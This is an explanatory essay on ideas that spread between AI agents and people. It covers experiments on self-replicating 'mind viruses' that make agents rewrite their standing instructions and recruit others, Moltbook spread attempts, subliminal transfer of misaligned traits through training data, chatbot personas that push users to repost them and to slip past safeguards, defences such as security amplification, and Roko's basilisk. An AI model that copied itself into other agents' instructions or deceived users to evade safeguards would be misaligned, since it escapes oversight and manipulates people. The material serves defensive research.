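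Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from carriers that never raised the subject. An agent reads its standing instructions whenever it starts, but it may overlook or ignore other files. When carriers tried to pass the idea on, they succeeded about 71% of the time if it was in their standing instructions and a little over half the time if it was elsewhere. Averaging over both kinds of carrier gives a p of about 0.50, or a threshold of two contacts.

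Agents might meet dozens of others a day, but the threshold of 1.8 contacts counts only contacts with agents that run on a susceptible model and haven't already caught the idea. If only one agent in five were susceptible, the threshold would be about nine contacts with agents of any kind. Each contact in this experiment was also a long private conversation between two agents, most of which had nothing else to do. The percentages are for the most successful ideas found in a search, so a typical idea would do much worse.

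### What made agents resist

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the four actions. Even when the researchers put the idea into its standing instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were blank. GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of AI supremacy in the coding team, but it adopted these ideas about as easily as Haiku 4.5 did.

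General capability therefore doesn't predict resistance well. Whether a model treats self-copying as a warning sign seems to matter more, and Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so whatever the message said. Part of the difference might be because the team developed its ideas mainly on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, but it also tried to develop ideas specifically against Sonnet and failed. All four researchers had ties to Anthropic, which makes Sonnet, so an independent replication would be useful.

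A short warning made even susceptible models resist. In one paragraph added to the agents' standing instructions, the researchers warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. Infection with the four actions stopped completely. In some conversations, the warned agent persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its own files.

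The team then searched for ideas that could beat the warning. They tested more than 150 candidates on Haiku 4.5 over 15 rounds, and none spread beyond a single new agent. The best infected that agent about 5% of the time. The warning probably works so well because hosts stopped passing these ideas on unless the copying instruction was prominent, and a prominent instruction is easy to recognise. The researchers didn't test the warning against a jailbreak, a text designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and they accept that one might get past it.

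Having unfinished work also protected agents, but mostly by distracting them. A carrier would start up, find a half-finished project in its files and not mention the idea. A strong personality didn't help much, and one agent playing a pirate accepted the idea in pirate slang. Just telling agents that they were meeting through a social network made them more suspicious and lowered infection rates considerably.

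### Searching a real network

The researchers next built a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Six agents filled it with posts. A new agent then came across a post containing the idea. If the agent saved the idea to its files, the researchers wiped its context and observed what it posted next.

The researchers searched extensively but found no post that infected a second agent after the first. Even a harmless message shown to agents with blank standing instructions did not spread that far. The first agent tended to rework the idea in the style of the philosophical posts around it, and the diluted version did not convince any other agent.

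Attempts to spread a self-replicating idea among AI agents had some success only when they combined the idea with ordinary malicious software. Once persuaded by the idea, an agent only had to install the software, which overwrote its standing instructions and did the copying, so the agent didn't have to reproduce anything faithfully itself. This worked for one step of transmission about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT-5.4, but it didn't work on Haiku.

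The real Moltbook opened in January 2026. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), about 185,000 active agents wrote more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments there in its first eight months. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts written up to 18 March. After removing a spam campaign that made up half of them, they found about 2,000 posts in which about 400 accounts tried to spread something like a mind virus.

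None of these attempts clearly succeeded. The most prominent one asked agents to post in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation in each post. A few agents complied, but seven accounts posting at regular intervals produced most of the traffic. The other agents stopped soon after those seven did, which suggests that they were not recruiting one another.

The best candidate for real spread was "Crustafarianism", a mock religion about memory and identity. It attracted more independent activity, some of which continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. But fewer than ten of the posts that included its installation instructions came from other agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the network, adds that public posts can't show how much of this activity came from agents acting by themselves rather than from people prompting them.

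Agents on Moltbook do influence one another in weaker ways. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that hostile posts early in a discussion made later replies more hostile, but agents usually dropped out of a quarrel instead of escalating it. They also adopted the norms of each community and objected when others broke them. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier research that found little evidence of stable influence or shared memory on the site. An agent that replies angrily to an angry post may not carry anything from it into its next conversation.

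The search for mind viruses began with a list of suspicious phrases, so it could have missed subtler viruses, and it covers less than three months. Still, an idea that was spreading quickly through explicit requests to copy it should have been easy to find.

### "Real but currently limited"

Papadopoulos and colleagues created ideas that spread from agent to agent without further help. The ideas worked best when the attacker knew which model the target ran on, and when the agents could rewrite their own standing instructions, had not been warned, and had time for a private conversation. Each condition holds somewhere, but an attacker needs most of them at once.

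Attackers also have easier options. In current coding teams, an attacker who takes over one agent can usually get into the machine that all the agents share. On a site like Moltbook, where any post can reach any agent, an attacker can write a thousand posts instead of designing one that persuades agents to write the rest.

Spreading a mind virus from agent to agent becomes worthwhile when the attacker can't reach the target directly. For example, a company might let one agent read outside email and another make payments, with several others in between. The researchers expect more such arrangements. They also point out that an established mind virus would be hard to remove, because a few agents still carrying it after a clean-up could reinfect the others.

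The experiments leave out conditions that could help or hinder the spread of these ideas, such as agents with months of accumulated files. A search that relies on a language model's suggestions mostly produces ideas that include an explicit request to be copied.

### Traits hidden in numbers

A warning about requests to pass something on does not help if the message contains no such request. Models can transmit traits through data that looks meaningless, at least during training.

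In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

Harmful traits could pass the same way. One teacher had learned to write insecure code, which also made it behave badly in other ways. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output and trained a student on the rest. A judging model still rated about 10% of the student's answers as misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students in the control groups.

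The models' shared starting point explains the transfer. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student begin with identical parameters, a single, sufficiently small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher, on any data, also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. As this result suggests, the owl preference generally didn't transfer between different models. It did transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because they share a starting point.

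The trait never transferred when the researchers showed a model the numbers in its prompt without training it on them, which limits what an attacker could do with this effect. The traits they chose were also simple, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to Nature Asia.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text can transfer positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between different families of models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), in its title, attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. If the title is right, other training methods might not transmit the traits. That would be hard to check for the OpenAI models that show the effect most reliably,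 because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training service.

Hidden transmission of this kind isn't self-replication either, because the student passes on its preference for owls only if somebody trains another model on its output. Companies routinely train new models on text from older ones, so a trait could still spread widely, but R would then depend on the developers' choices rather than on anything the trait makes its host do.

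### A bias that fades

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried to spread a hidden bias through conversation alone. They first tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find those that made one small model more likely to name a certain animal, an effect nobody fully understands. They then told the first agent in a chain of six to love one of these numbers and to spread that love along the chain. The agents discussed the number in their messages, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

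Agents further down the chain named the animal more often than usual, but the effect shrank with every step, and by the end the rate was close to normal. Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also raised the rate somewhat, so a comparison with agents that had no conversation would exaggerate the hidden effect. The link between number and animal is specific to each model, so an agent running on a different model might favor the number without favoring the animal. The paper's original subtitle used the phrase "viral misalignment", while the version listed by the ICML conference refers to "spreading subliminal biases", which better describes an effect that fades.

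This result does not necessarily contradict Cloud's finding that numbers in a prompt do nothing, because the experiments differed. Cloud's model read ordinary-looking sequences from a biased teacher, whereas Weckbecker's agents talked about one number that the researchers had picked out of a thousand for its effect.

An openly stated bias can weaken or grow as it passes between agents. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) reports that when researchers gave one agent in a chain a bias, the bias generally had less influence on the decisions of agents further down the chain, although it didn't weaken at every step. An agent at the centre of a network affected the others much more than an agent at the edge did. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), by contrast, bias grew as decisions passed from agent to agent in every arrangement the researchers tried. In one case, a single neutral-looking sentence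 led the first agent to favour the youngest candidate, and each later agent treated that reasoning as confirmation.

A possible explanation is that the second study worked with biases the models already had. Each agent would then push the decision a little further in the direction it already favored. People do something similar when they redraw Sperber's crooked star as a regular one. If this explanation is right, an attacker would find it much easier to amplify a model's existing biases than to spread a foreign idea.

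Repeated exposure also helps an idea last. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) reports that neutral agents shifted further when they had more contact with agents whose opinions never changed, and faster than a standard mathematical model of human opinion predicts. But those biased agents are a constant source, like the seven Moltbook accounts, so the result doesn't show what would happen once they stopped communicating.

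### Personas that people repost

People may spread some ideas from one chatbot to another. In September 2025, Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, based on reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which covers the same phenomenon, describes people posting on behalf of chatbots that claim to be sentient and preach a quasi-religious ideology about "The Spiral". Lopez reports that these personas persuade their users to promote certain interests, including "awakening" more such personas. Lopez also reports that most of the users are not psychotic and that many cases are fairly harmless.

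In the supposed cycle, a chatbot writes a text that describes its persona, its user posts the text online, and another user pastes it into a chatbot, which takes on the persona and writes a new text. This would make the idea self-replicating even though the chatbots never communicate directly.

Chat logs examined by Moore and colleagues provide independent evidence for part of the cycle. One user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot encouraged this by claiming that the message had caused "emergent behavior". So people do use such texts as the theory says, although this user copied the message between conversations rather than passing it to other people.

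The evidence for spread between people is much weaker. Lopez searched for accounts of this kind, so the number found doesn't show how many people saw the texts and ignored them, and nobody can estimate R without knowing that. The similarity of the personas doesn't prove a common ancestor either, because many of these people were using the same few chatbots, which could have produced similar personas independently.

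The mind virus experiments make this second explanation more plausible. The ideas that spread well among agents were full of consciousness, persistence and resonance, much like the Reddit personas. But when Papadopoulos and colleagues looked at drafts that had not gone through any selection, 96% already contained the theme of consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of the successful ideas. When they rewrote the request to avoid hinting at the theme, 53% of the drafts still contained it. Most of the other models they tried showed similar tendencies. The themes do seem to help harmful ideologies spread, but models also produce them without picking them up from other agents.

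Lopez's parasite analogy also implies that the users are hosts. A reader's reply to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that they may instead be misguided altruists who believe they are helping fellow sentient beings in danger. Their motives don't affect R, but they do affect whether anyone has been captured. Someone who reposts a text out of sympathy is acting on their own judgement, unless they would change their mind if they learned how the chatbot came to write it.

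*Persona Parasitology* criticizes most of the discussion for being descriptive and asks what the analogy predicts. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the texts cause the spread, new cases should appear mainly among people who have read them, and the wording should form family trees like those of the Iraq war petition. If the chatbots are the source, personas should also appear among people who have never read such a text, and they should become rarer everywhere at once when a company changes its model.

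## Can defence be made cheaper than attack?

A one-paragraph warning stopped several self-replicating ideas from spreading among AI agents, because its writers knew what such ideas look like. Nobody knows what an input that captures a person would look like, so a defender has to remove weaknesses without finding them first.

In 2016, Christiano proposed a way to make AI systems harder to attack, which he called security amplification. Developers often train these systems to imitate people or win their approval, so the systems may inherit human weaknesses, including any magic phrase that works on people. He suggested combining many copies of a fallible judge into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy, then repeating the process with the group as the new judge.

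### Many judges who each see very little

Simply letting the copies vote protects only against random lapses. Suppose a judge goes wrong at random on one day in a million. If three copies vote and their lapses are independent, the majority will be wrong on about three days in a trillion. But an argument that fools one copy fools all of them, so adding more copies to the vote doesn't help against it.

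Christiano therefore suggested that no copy should see the whole message, a method he called meta-execution. One copy receives a question about a message it can't read, and splits the question into smaller ones for other copies. They split their questions further if necessary, until some copies look only at single words. The attacker no longer controls exactly what each copy reads, and can succeed only by writing something that becomes harmful after several cautious copies have reworked it.

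The method needs a judge that is fairly secure to begin with. If random inputs often make the judge behave badly, the copies' questions to one another will also make it behave badly. Each round also has to multiply the difficulty of an attack, because adding a fixed amount achieves little. If an attack initially takes a million trials, it will take 21 million after 20 rounds that each add a million, but about a trillion after 20 rounds that each double the number.

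### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. In one, the judge fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". A group of copies of the judge could understand a sentence containing this phrase without any of them reading the whole sentence. Each word would go to a different copy. Other copies would work with descriptions such as "the claim that X isn't doing Y", and ask the copies who saw the words when they needed details.

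A copy might still produce the phrase on its own, so the copies also vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force them to produce any particular unusual phrase. Random wording doesn't help if the phrase is common, but the method already requires a judge that doesn't fail on phrases as common as "one more".

An unreasonably compelling argument is harder to deal with, because somebody has to assess the reasoning as well as the words. Copies could each check whether one conclusion follows from its premises. If the argument still convinces the group, a copy may have missed an error in its step, and splitting that step further might reveal it. Or the summary of the steps may mislead the judge. An attacker could look for an argument that convinces the judge in full, in summary, and at every further level of review.

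An argument that survives every review would limit what the method can achieve. If finding one takes a billion trials, adding more rounds can't make an attack take more trials than that. A defence that takes a million trials to beat at first, and twice as many after each round, would stop improving after ten rounds. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example of such an argument, and suspected that it may simply be convincing for good reasons. However, copies of one judge could share a blind spot that affects every level.

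The last weakness is faulty intuition. People can answer some questions in twenty seconds without being able to explain their answer, so the group can't split the judgement into smaller ones. Christiano imagines someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. The group could ask about many random variations of the thought experiment, compare the answers with reactions to similar cases, and treat the panic as one piece of evidence. An attacker would then need to find an intuition that fails in the same way across most of the variations.

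### Is a simple question a safe question?

Splitting helps only if it eventually produces questions too simple to contain an attack. Christiano suggested measuring a question's complexity by how likely it is to come up. Suppose a person picks questions at random by various harmless methods, and let µ(Q) be the probability of picking question Q. Its complexity is then

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

so a question with a one-in-a-million chance has a complexity of about 20 bits.

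Part of a question is simpler than the whole if it could belong to many different questions. "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it comes up more often than either. Christiano estimated that if a question has 16 parts, each part will be simpler than the whole as long as nobody who sees that part has more than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. He expected someone to find a better definition.

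Christiano also considered testing whether simple questions are safe. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about two million a year. If they looked for dangerous ones, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so they could check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that this many questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt fairly unsafe about 10^30, and didn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear. A random search of 100 million phrases would have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the three-word phrase from the section on search.

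Splitting questions also makes the judge less capable. A translator knows more about French than they can explain, so a group whose members each see one word will translate badly. Christiano accepted this loss and hoped the group could make up for it by consulting outside sources, such as dictionaries. Wei Dai, who had suggested the translation example, replied that understanding what somebody wants is a similar skill, so the group would take requests too literally and often fail to notice that a sentence was ambiguous. It could ask outside people for help, but long questions might corrupt those people, and short ones wouldn't draw out everything they know.

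Others doubted that trustworthy judges would form a trustworthy group. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky compared the scheme to a group of good people shuffling symbols according to rules, whose goodness can't affect the result if none of them understands what the symbols mean together. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but thought it required particular kinds of optimisation, which he hoped to keep out of the group.

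In a note he later added to his proposal, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own.

### What twenty doublings cost

Even if every round doubled the difficulty of an attack, the defence might require too much work. Suppose each round replaces every judge with a team of five. After 20 rounds, one judgement requires 5^20, or about 10^14, of the original judges. If each of them works for one second, checking a single message takes three million years of work.

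If each round multiplies the cost of an attack by a and the cost of defence by d, then n rounds multiply the ratio of attack cost to defence cost by (a/d)^n. In this example, 20 rounds make the attack about a million times more expensive and the defence about 100 trillion times more expensive, so the ratio is multiplied by (2/5)^20, or about one in 100 million.

Christiano's solution was to replace the team after every round with a single low-compute judge trained to imitate its answers. If the training takes a million examples, each round requires five million judgements and 20 rounds require 100 million. The defender does this training only once, and afterwards each message needs one judgement from the trained judge.

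But compression can introduce new weaknesses. Security amplification removes only weaknesses that came from the original human judge, and a trained network may have adversarial examples of its own. If each compression loses 30% of the difficulty of attacking, a round makes attacks 1.4 times as hard instead of twice as hard, and 20 rounds make them only about 840 times as hard. If each compression loses half, attacks get no harder.

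The acceptable slowdown from a defence depends on its purpose. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano called even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed", because AI developers who accepted it would have to compete with others who didn't. Yudkowsky could have accepted a slowdown of about 20 times. A bank that only needs to protect a few very large payments could accept a far greater one.

### The vigilance people already have

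People have defences of their own. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people constantly assess both the speaker and the content of what they hear. It compares this to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but also watch where they are going, usually without noticing.

Checking content can take little effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. If you think a friend is a doctor and someone says that friend is only 22, you'll notice the problem without looking for it.

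Even small children show some vigilance. At 16 months they notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. Mercier (2017) reviewed the psychological evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* and concluded that the mechanisms of vigilance work well.

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to show the opposite. The researchers told participants they would learn words from Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them statements such as "A Monishna is a star". A signal after each statement indicated whether it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed them automatically and needed extra effort to reject them.

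Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer believed them automatically. The reply is persuasive, but it also suggests that an attacker could get listeners to believe claims that seem unimportant when they hear them.

People are also bad at detecting lies from someone's behaviour, even when they have been trained to do it and even when the liar is a three-year-old child. Checking what the person says works better, but only when the listener knows something about the subject. In the experiments on AI persuasion, people seemed unable to notice inaccurate claims.

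Mercier also argues from evolution that humans depend so much on communication that, if they are reasonably well adapted, they shouldn't be strongly gullible. That's a good reason to expect defences against the kinds of persuader our ancestors met, but those ancestors never faced inputs that a computer had optimised against a model of their brains. Vigilance towards claims also doesn't protect people from inputs that make no claims, such as a flickering screen.

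A weaker kind of influence can get past vigilance because resisting it isn't worth the effort. Someone choosing between two nearly identical toothpastes loses nothing by following an advertisement. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's later book, *Not Born Yesterday*, accepts that this isn't gullibility but points out that manipulators can still exploit it. The adversary in the reward game exploited a similar indifference, since its players had no reason to prefer either option.

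Vigilance also works less well when an idea has spread widely. Ten people who repeat a claim may all have heard it from the same source, but listeners rarely check. Sperber and colleagues think individual vigilance often fails to stop mistaken ideas and undeserved reputations from spreading through whole populations. Courts, professional qualifications and scientific peer review can do better, partly because a few specialists check claims for everyone else.

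### Refusing to be convinced

A defence that takes less effort is to stop accepting conclusions just because the arguments for them seem convincing. In the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recommends this for some subjects. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, and the rebuttals to those. Reading other cranks finally helped him, because they were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

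Alexander's reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds that a claim is true:

new odds = old odds × P(argument sounds convincing, if the claim is true) / P(argument sounds convincing, if the claim is false)

If the arguments for false claims are as convincing as those for true ones, hearing a convincing argument doesn't change the odds that a claim is true. Suppose a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true. An expert who finds 90% of arguments for true claims convincing, but only 30% of those for false ones, should raise this to about 3% after hearing a convincing argument. Someone who finds 90% of both convincing should stay at 1%.

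Under this rule, arguments from a skilled attacker also deserve less weight. An attacker who tries thousands of false arguments and uses only the best one pushes the bottom of the fraction towards 1. How convincing that argument sounds then mostly reflects how long the attacker searched, and is little evidence that the argument is true.

This defence takes little effort because nobody has to find the flaw in an argument, and it could protect even against an argument that passes every level of Christiano's review. But it also blocks good arguments. Alexander notes that to people from some backgrounds, "astrology doesn't work" sounds like a strange belief. If everybody refused to consider strange ideas, nobody would discover that something basic was wrong. He therefore trusts his own reason in most areas, and is glad that some people never learn to distrust theirs.

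The rarer attacks are, the more honest arguments a filter rejects for each attack it stops. Suppose someone hears 1,000 serious arguments a year, one of which is an attempt to capture their mind. A filter that rejects 99% of attacks and 10% of honest arguments will reject about 100 honest arguments for every attack it stops. This is worthwhile only if being captured would be at least 100 times as bad as missing one honest argument. Being talked into a ruinous investment probably would be that bad, but being talked into an opinion about ancient history usually wouldn't.

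Distrust can also make people worse at deciding whom to trust. Harkness (2020), writing about Mercier's work, cites experiments by Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at judging who deserved trust. One explanation is that people learn to judge this by trusting others and sometimes getting hurt. But the causation could run the other way, since people who judge others well take less risk when they trust.

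Refusing arguments also gives the attacker another target, because someone who defers to professors instead can be fooled by a fake professor. Once a cult has captured a person, the same refusal protects the cult's beliefs from anyone who tries to argue that person out of them.

### Waiting and asking someone else

Delay is useful because many effects fade, as the effects of altered pictures and persuasive chatbots mostly did. Someone who always waits a month before making a large payment will escape many attacks but miss some good opportunities. Waiting won't help if they keep talking to the attacker in the meantime, as people in long chatbot conversations did.

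A second opinion helps most when it comes from someone with different weaknesses. Suppose an input has a 10% chance of working on any one person, and a payment needs approval from three people. If their weaknesses are independent, the chance that the input works on all three is 0.1%. If they share the same weaknesses, so that it works on all of them or none, the chance is still 10%. The altered images in the vision experiments also fooled networks that weren't used to make them, so choosing different judges doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

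Asking for advice can also expose the adviser to the input, and forwarding a dangerous message to a friend helps it spread. A safer method is to describe only the request, such as "a man I met online wants me to send him my savings", which the adviser can judge without reading the man's letters. This is a simple version of Christiano's idea that no judge should see the whole input.

Differences between people also make attacks more expensive when each person needs a separate input. If finding each input costs £1,000, the search alone costs £1 billion for a million people.

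### The perfect virus detector

In the 1980s, the American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus. Suppose a perfect detector existed. An attacker could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. Either verdict would be wrong, so the detector can't be perfect.

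Antivirus software works well enough that people pay for it. It looks for known viruses and suspicious behaviour, sometimes makes mistakes, and receives updates when new viruses appear. Cohen proved that every detector gets at least one program wrong, but not that it gets many wrong or that attackers will find those programs before the next update. A detector can catch every virus by blocking every program it can't prove safe, but it will then block many harmless ones.

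Even if every way of judging arguments has some argument that defeats it, a person might never meet that argument. The attacker in Cohen's proof also needs a way to run the detector, and nobody can run an exact copy of a particular person's mind. His result therefore doesn't prove that defence must fail, just as the existence of a capturing input doesn't prove that it is easy to find.

### Paying once or paying for every message

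An attacker pays only once to find an input that works on many people, but defenders have to pay to check every message, including the harmless ones. Suppose finding the input costs £1 million, and a billion people each receive 100 messages a day. If checking a message costs a hundredth of a penny, the defence costs £10 million a day.

Defence can cost much more than attack and still be worth paying for, as long as it costs less than the harm it prevents. Spread over a billion people, £10 million a day is a penny each. Defenders can also share information about attacks. Once somebody has identified a harmful input, a filter can block exact copies of it for almost nothing, and an attacker who can't get around the filter by changing a few words has to pay for a new search. This works better against a fixed picture or text than against a chatbot that writes something new for each person.

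Defenders can also save money by checking actions instead of messages. Someone who receives 100 messages a day gets 36,500 a year, but may make only ten important, hard-to-reverse decisions in that time. For the same total cost, each decision could get a check that costs 3,650 times as much as the check on a message. A bank that requires a second signature on large transfers doesn't need to know what persuaded the first person to sign. But this protects only against actions that somebody has thought to check, and it doesn't help a person who has come to believe something harmful but hasn't yet acted on it.

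## Should an idea be suppressed because it might be dangerous?

In July 2010, a user called Roko posted on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. The AI would gain nothing by threatening people who had never thought of it, so reading the argument seemed to put the reader in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic.

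The argument later became famous as Roko's basilisk. LessWrong's users mostly rejected it, but that doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky was right to delete it.

### A threat from the future

The argument builds on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* uses, two cooperators get $10 each and two defectors get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way end up with $1 each.

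Now suppose you play against an exact copy of yourself. You will both make the same choice, so you get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, you should still defect, because your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, under which the copies cooperate. The players don't have to communicate or even live at the same time, as long as each knows how the other decides.

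Roko noticed that blackmail might work in the same way. Suppose Alice has read the code of Bob, a program that nobody has run yet. The code would make Bob do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she doesn't. Alice may decide to pay, although Bob doesn't exist. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't punish her, because by then it couldn't change her choice. Alice would see this in his code and keep her money.

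Roko applied this to AI:

1. A benevolent, superintelligent AI would do so much good that it would matter a great deal how soon people built it.
2. It would therefore want people in the past to have given more money to the cause.
3. It couldn't send them a threat, but people able to predict it would respond to a threat that they expected it to carry out.
4. So it might commit itself to punishing those who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and didn't give all their spare income to reducing them. It would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, because they were best able to predict it.

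Roko concluded from this that nobody should build an AI with the goal Yudkowsky favoured, which was roughly to do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Many later accounts instead present his argument as a reason to donate.

### What the threat needs

Four things have to hold for the threat to work:

- Somebody builds an AI of this kind.
- The AI can predict or simulate a particular person well enough to know what they knew and did.
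- Carrying out the threat still benefits the AI once it exists.
- The person can model the AI well enough for the threat to influence them.

The second condition may be easy to meet for people who are still alive. The AI could use donation records and old forum posts to find out who knew about the argument and what they gave, then punish them directly. To punish someone who had died, it would have to create a copy of them, and the threat would only work on people who care what happens to their copies.

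An accurate copy of a person may be impossible, because almost none of their behaviour is recorded, and more computing can't recover information that left no trace.

Computing limits constrain the person more than the AI. A person can't have the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet, as Alice had Bob's, and couldn't run a superintelligence in their head even with the code. The falling price of computing will help the AI much more than the person.

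Without the AI's code, a person can't distinguish a real threat from a bluff. The AI would prefer people to believe in the punishment and donate, and then not punish anyone. If people in 2010 couldn't tell which kind of AI they were dealing with, its actual policy had no effect on what they did, so it gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. Yudkowsky made this objection on Reddit in 2014, adding that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail even if they tried. This seems to me the strongest objection, because it applies even if timeless decision theory is right.

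### Objections that cheaper computing can't remove

The simplest objection is that punishing people for what they did in the past wastes resources, since it can't change what they did. But this relies on causal decision theory, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that most arguments against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma also count against this objection.

People can also refuse to give in to blackmail. If the AI can predict them well enough to blackmail them, it can also predict that they will refuse, so it has no reason to threaten them. Yudkowsky has illustrated a similar policy with a game in which two players split $10, and both get nothing if they disagree. Suppose he thinks $5 is fair and the other player demands $6. He agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player can expect slightly less than $5 on average and gains nothing by demanding more than $5.

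In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, a user called Jiro asked what happens if a blackmailing AI commits to punishing people even when it has no incentive to. Refusing to give in wouldn't protect anyone from such an AI, but the AI would get nothing in return, which should make such AIs rarer. According to LessWrong, nobody has proved that a policy of refusal always works or that timeless decision theory leads agents to give in to blackmail.

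Another objection is that a benevolent AI wouldn't torture anyone, because torture violates the human values it is supposed to follow. This defeats Roko's version but not one with a malevolent AI.

Finally, people can also imagine an AI that punishes everyone who helped to build it, or one that rewards its helpers and leaves everyone else alone. Without some reason to think Roko's AI is more likely than these alternatives, the threats give nobody a reason to act either way.

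### Why Yudkowsky deleted it

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in his reply to the post. He wrote that people should never think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He said he was banning the post because it might give people nightmares and might give future superintelligences a reason to carry out blackmail. He doubted that anyone knew enough to give them that reason, and wasn't sure that he did. But he also referred to "a genuinely dangerous thought", so readers could reasonably conclude that he believed the argument.

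On Reddit, he later called his outburst foolish and said he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He had worried that somebody might fix its flaws and produce a variant that worked. He saw no possible benefit to readers in learning about the idea, so he thought even a small chance of harm justified deleting it. He compared posting it to Langford's villains painting their picture on walls.

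His two accounts are compatible, because he also doubted in the original comment that anyone could meet the conditions. The later reasoning is sound if deletion has no downside and reliably reduces the number of people who see the idea, but neither was true in this case.

### How the ban affected the idea's fame

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to the LessWrong article on RationalWiki, a site that often criticised the forum. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that the forum's members believed the argument. Because LessWrong still banned the topic, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years. However, its editors mistook Roko's criticism of Yudkowsky's plans for an attempt to promote them.

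According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, people first called the basilisk "the Forbidden Post". A LessWrong user coined its present name in early 2011, but the name only began trending on Google in late 2012. In 2014, the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

People often cite the ban as an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Banning the idea very probably did make it more famous, since much of the coverage was about the ban. But the idea also had a memorable name and a frightening story, and nobody can say how far it would have spread without the ban.

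The case is also weak evidence about suppression in general, because when a moderator deletes something and nobody notices, it never becomes a famous example. LessWrong likewise cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

Another drawback of the ban was that it stopped people on the forum from publicly explaining why they rejected the argument. Several users in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* wanted a plain official explanation, because people who searched for the idea found RationalWiki first. One thought Yudkowsky should have used Roko's post as a teaching moment.

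### What we know about the distress

Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had "terrible nightmares" about the possibility of such punishment. The report is second-hand, and the person stayed anonymous. Later retellings seem to have turned the nightmares into one reader's nervous breakdown, and then into several readers' breakdowns.

A more recent case is Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a group called the Zizians. The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted a blog post about her belief that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This belief nearly reverses Roko's threat, in which the AI punishes people for doing too little. The report doesn't establish how much Roko's argument contributed to her beliefs.

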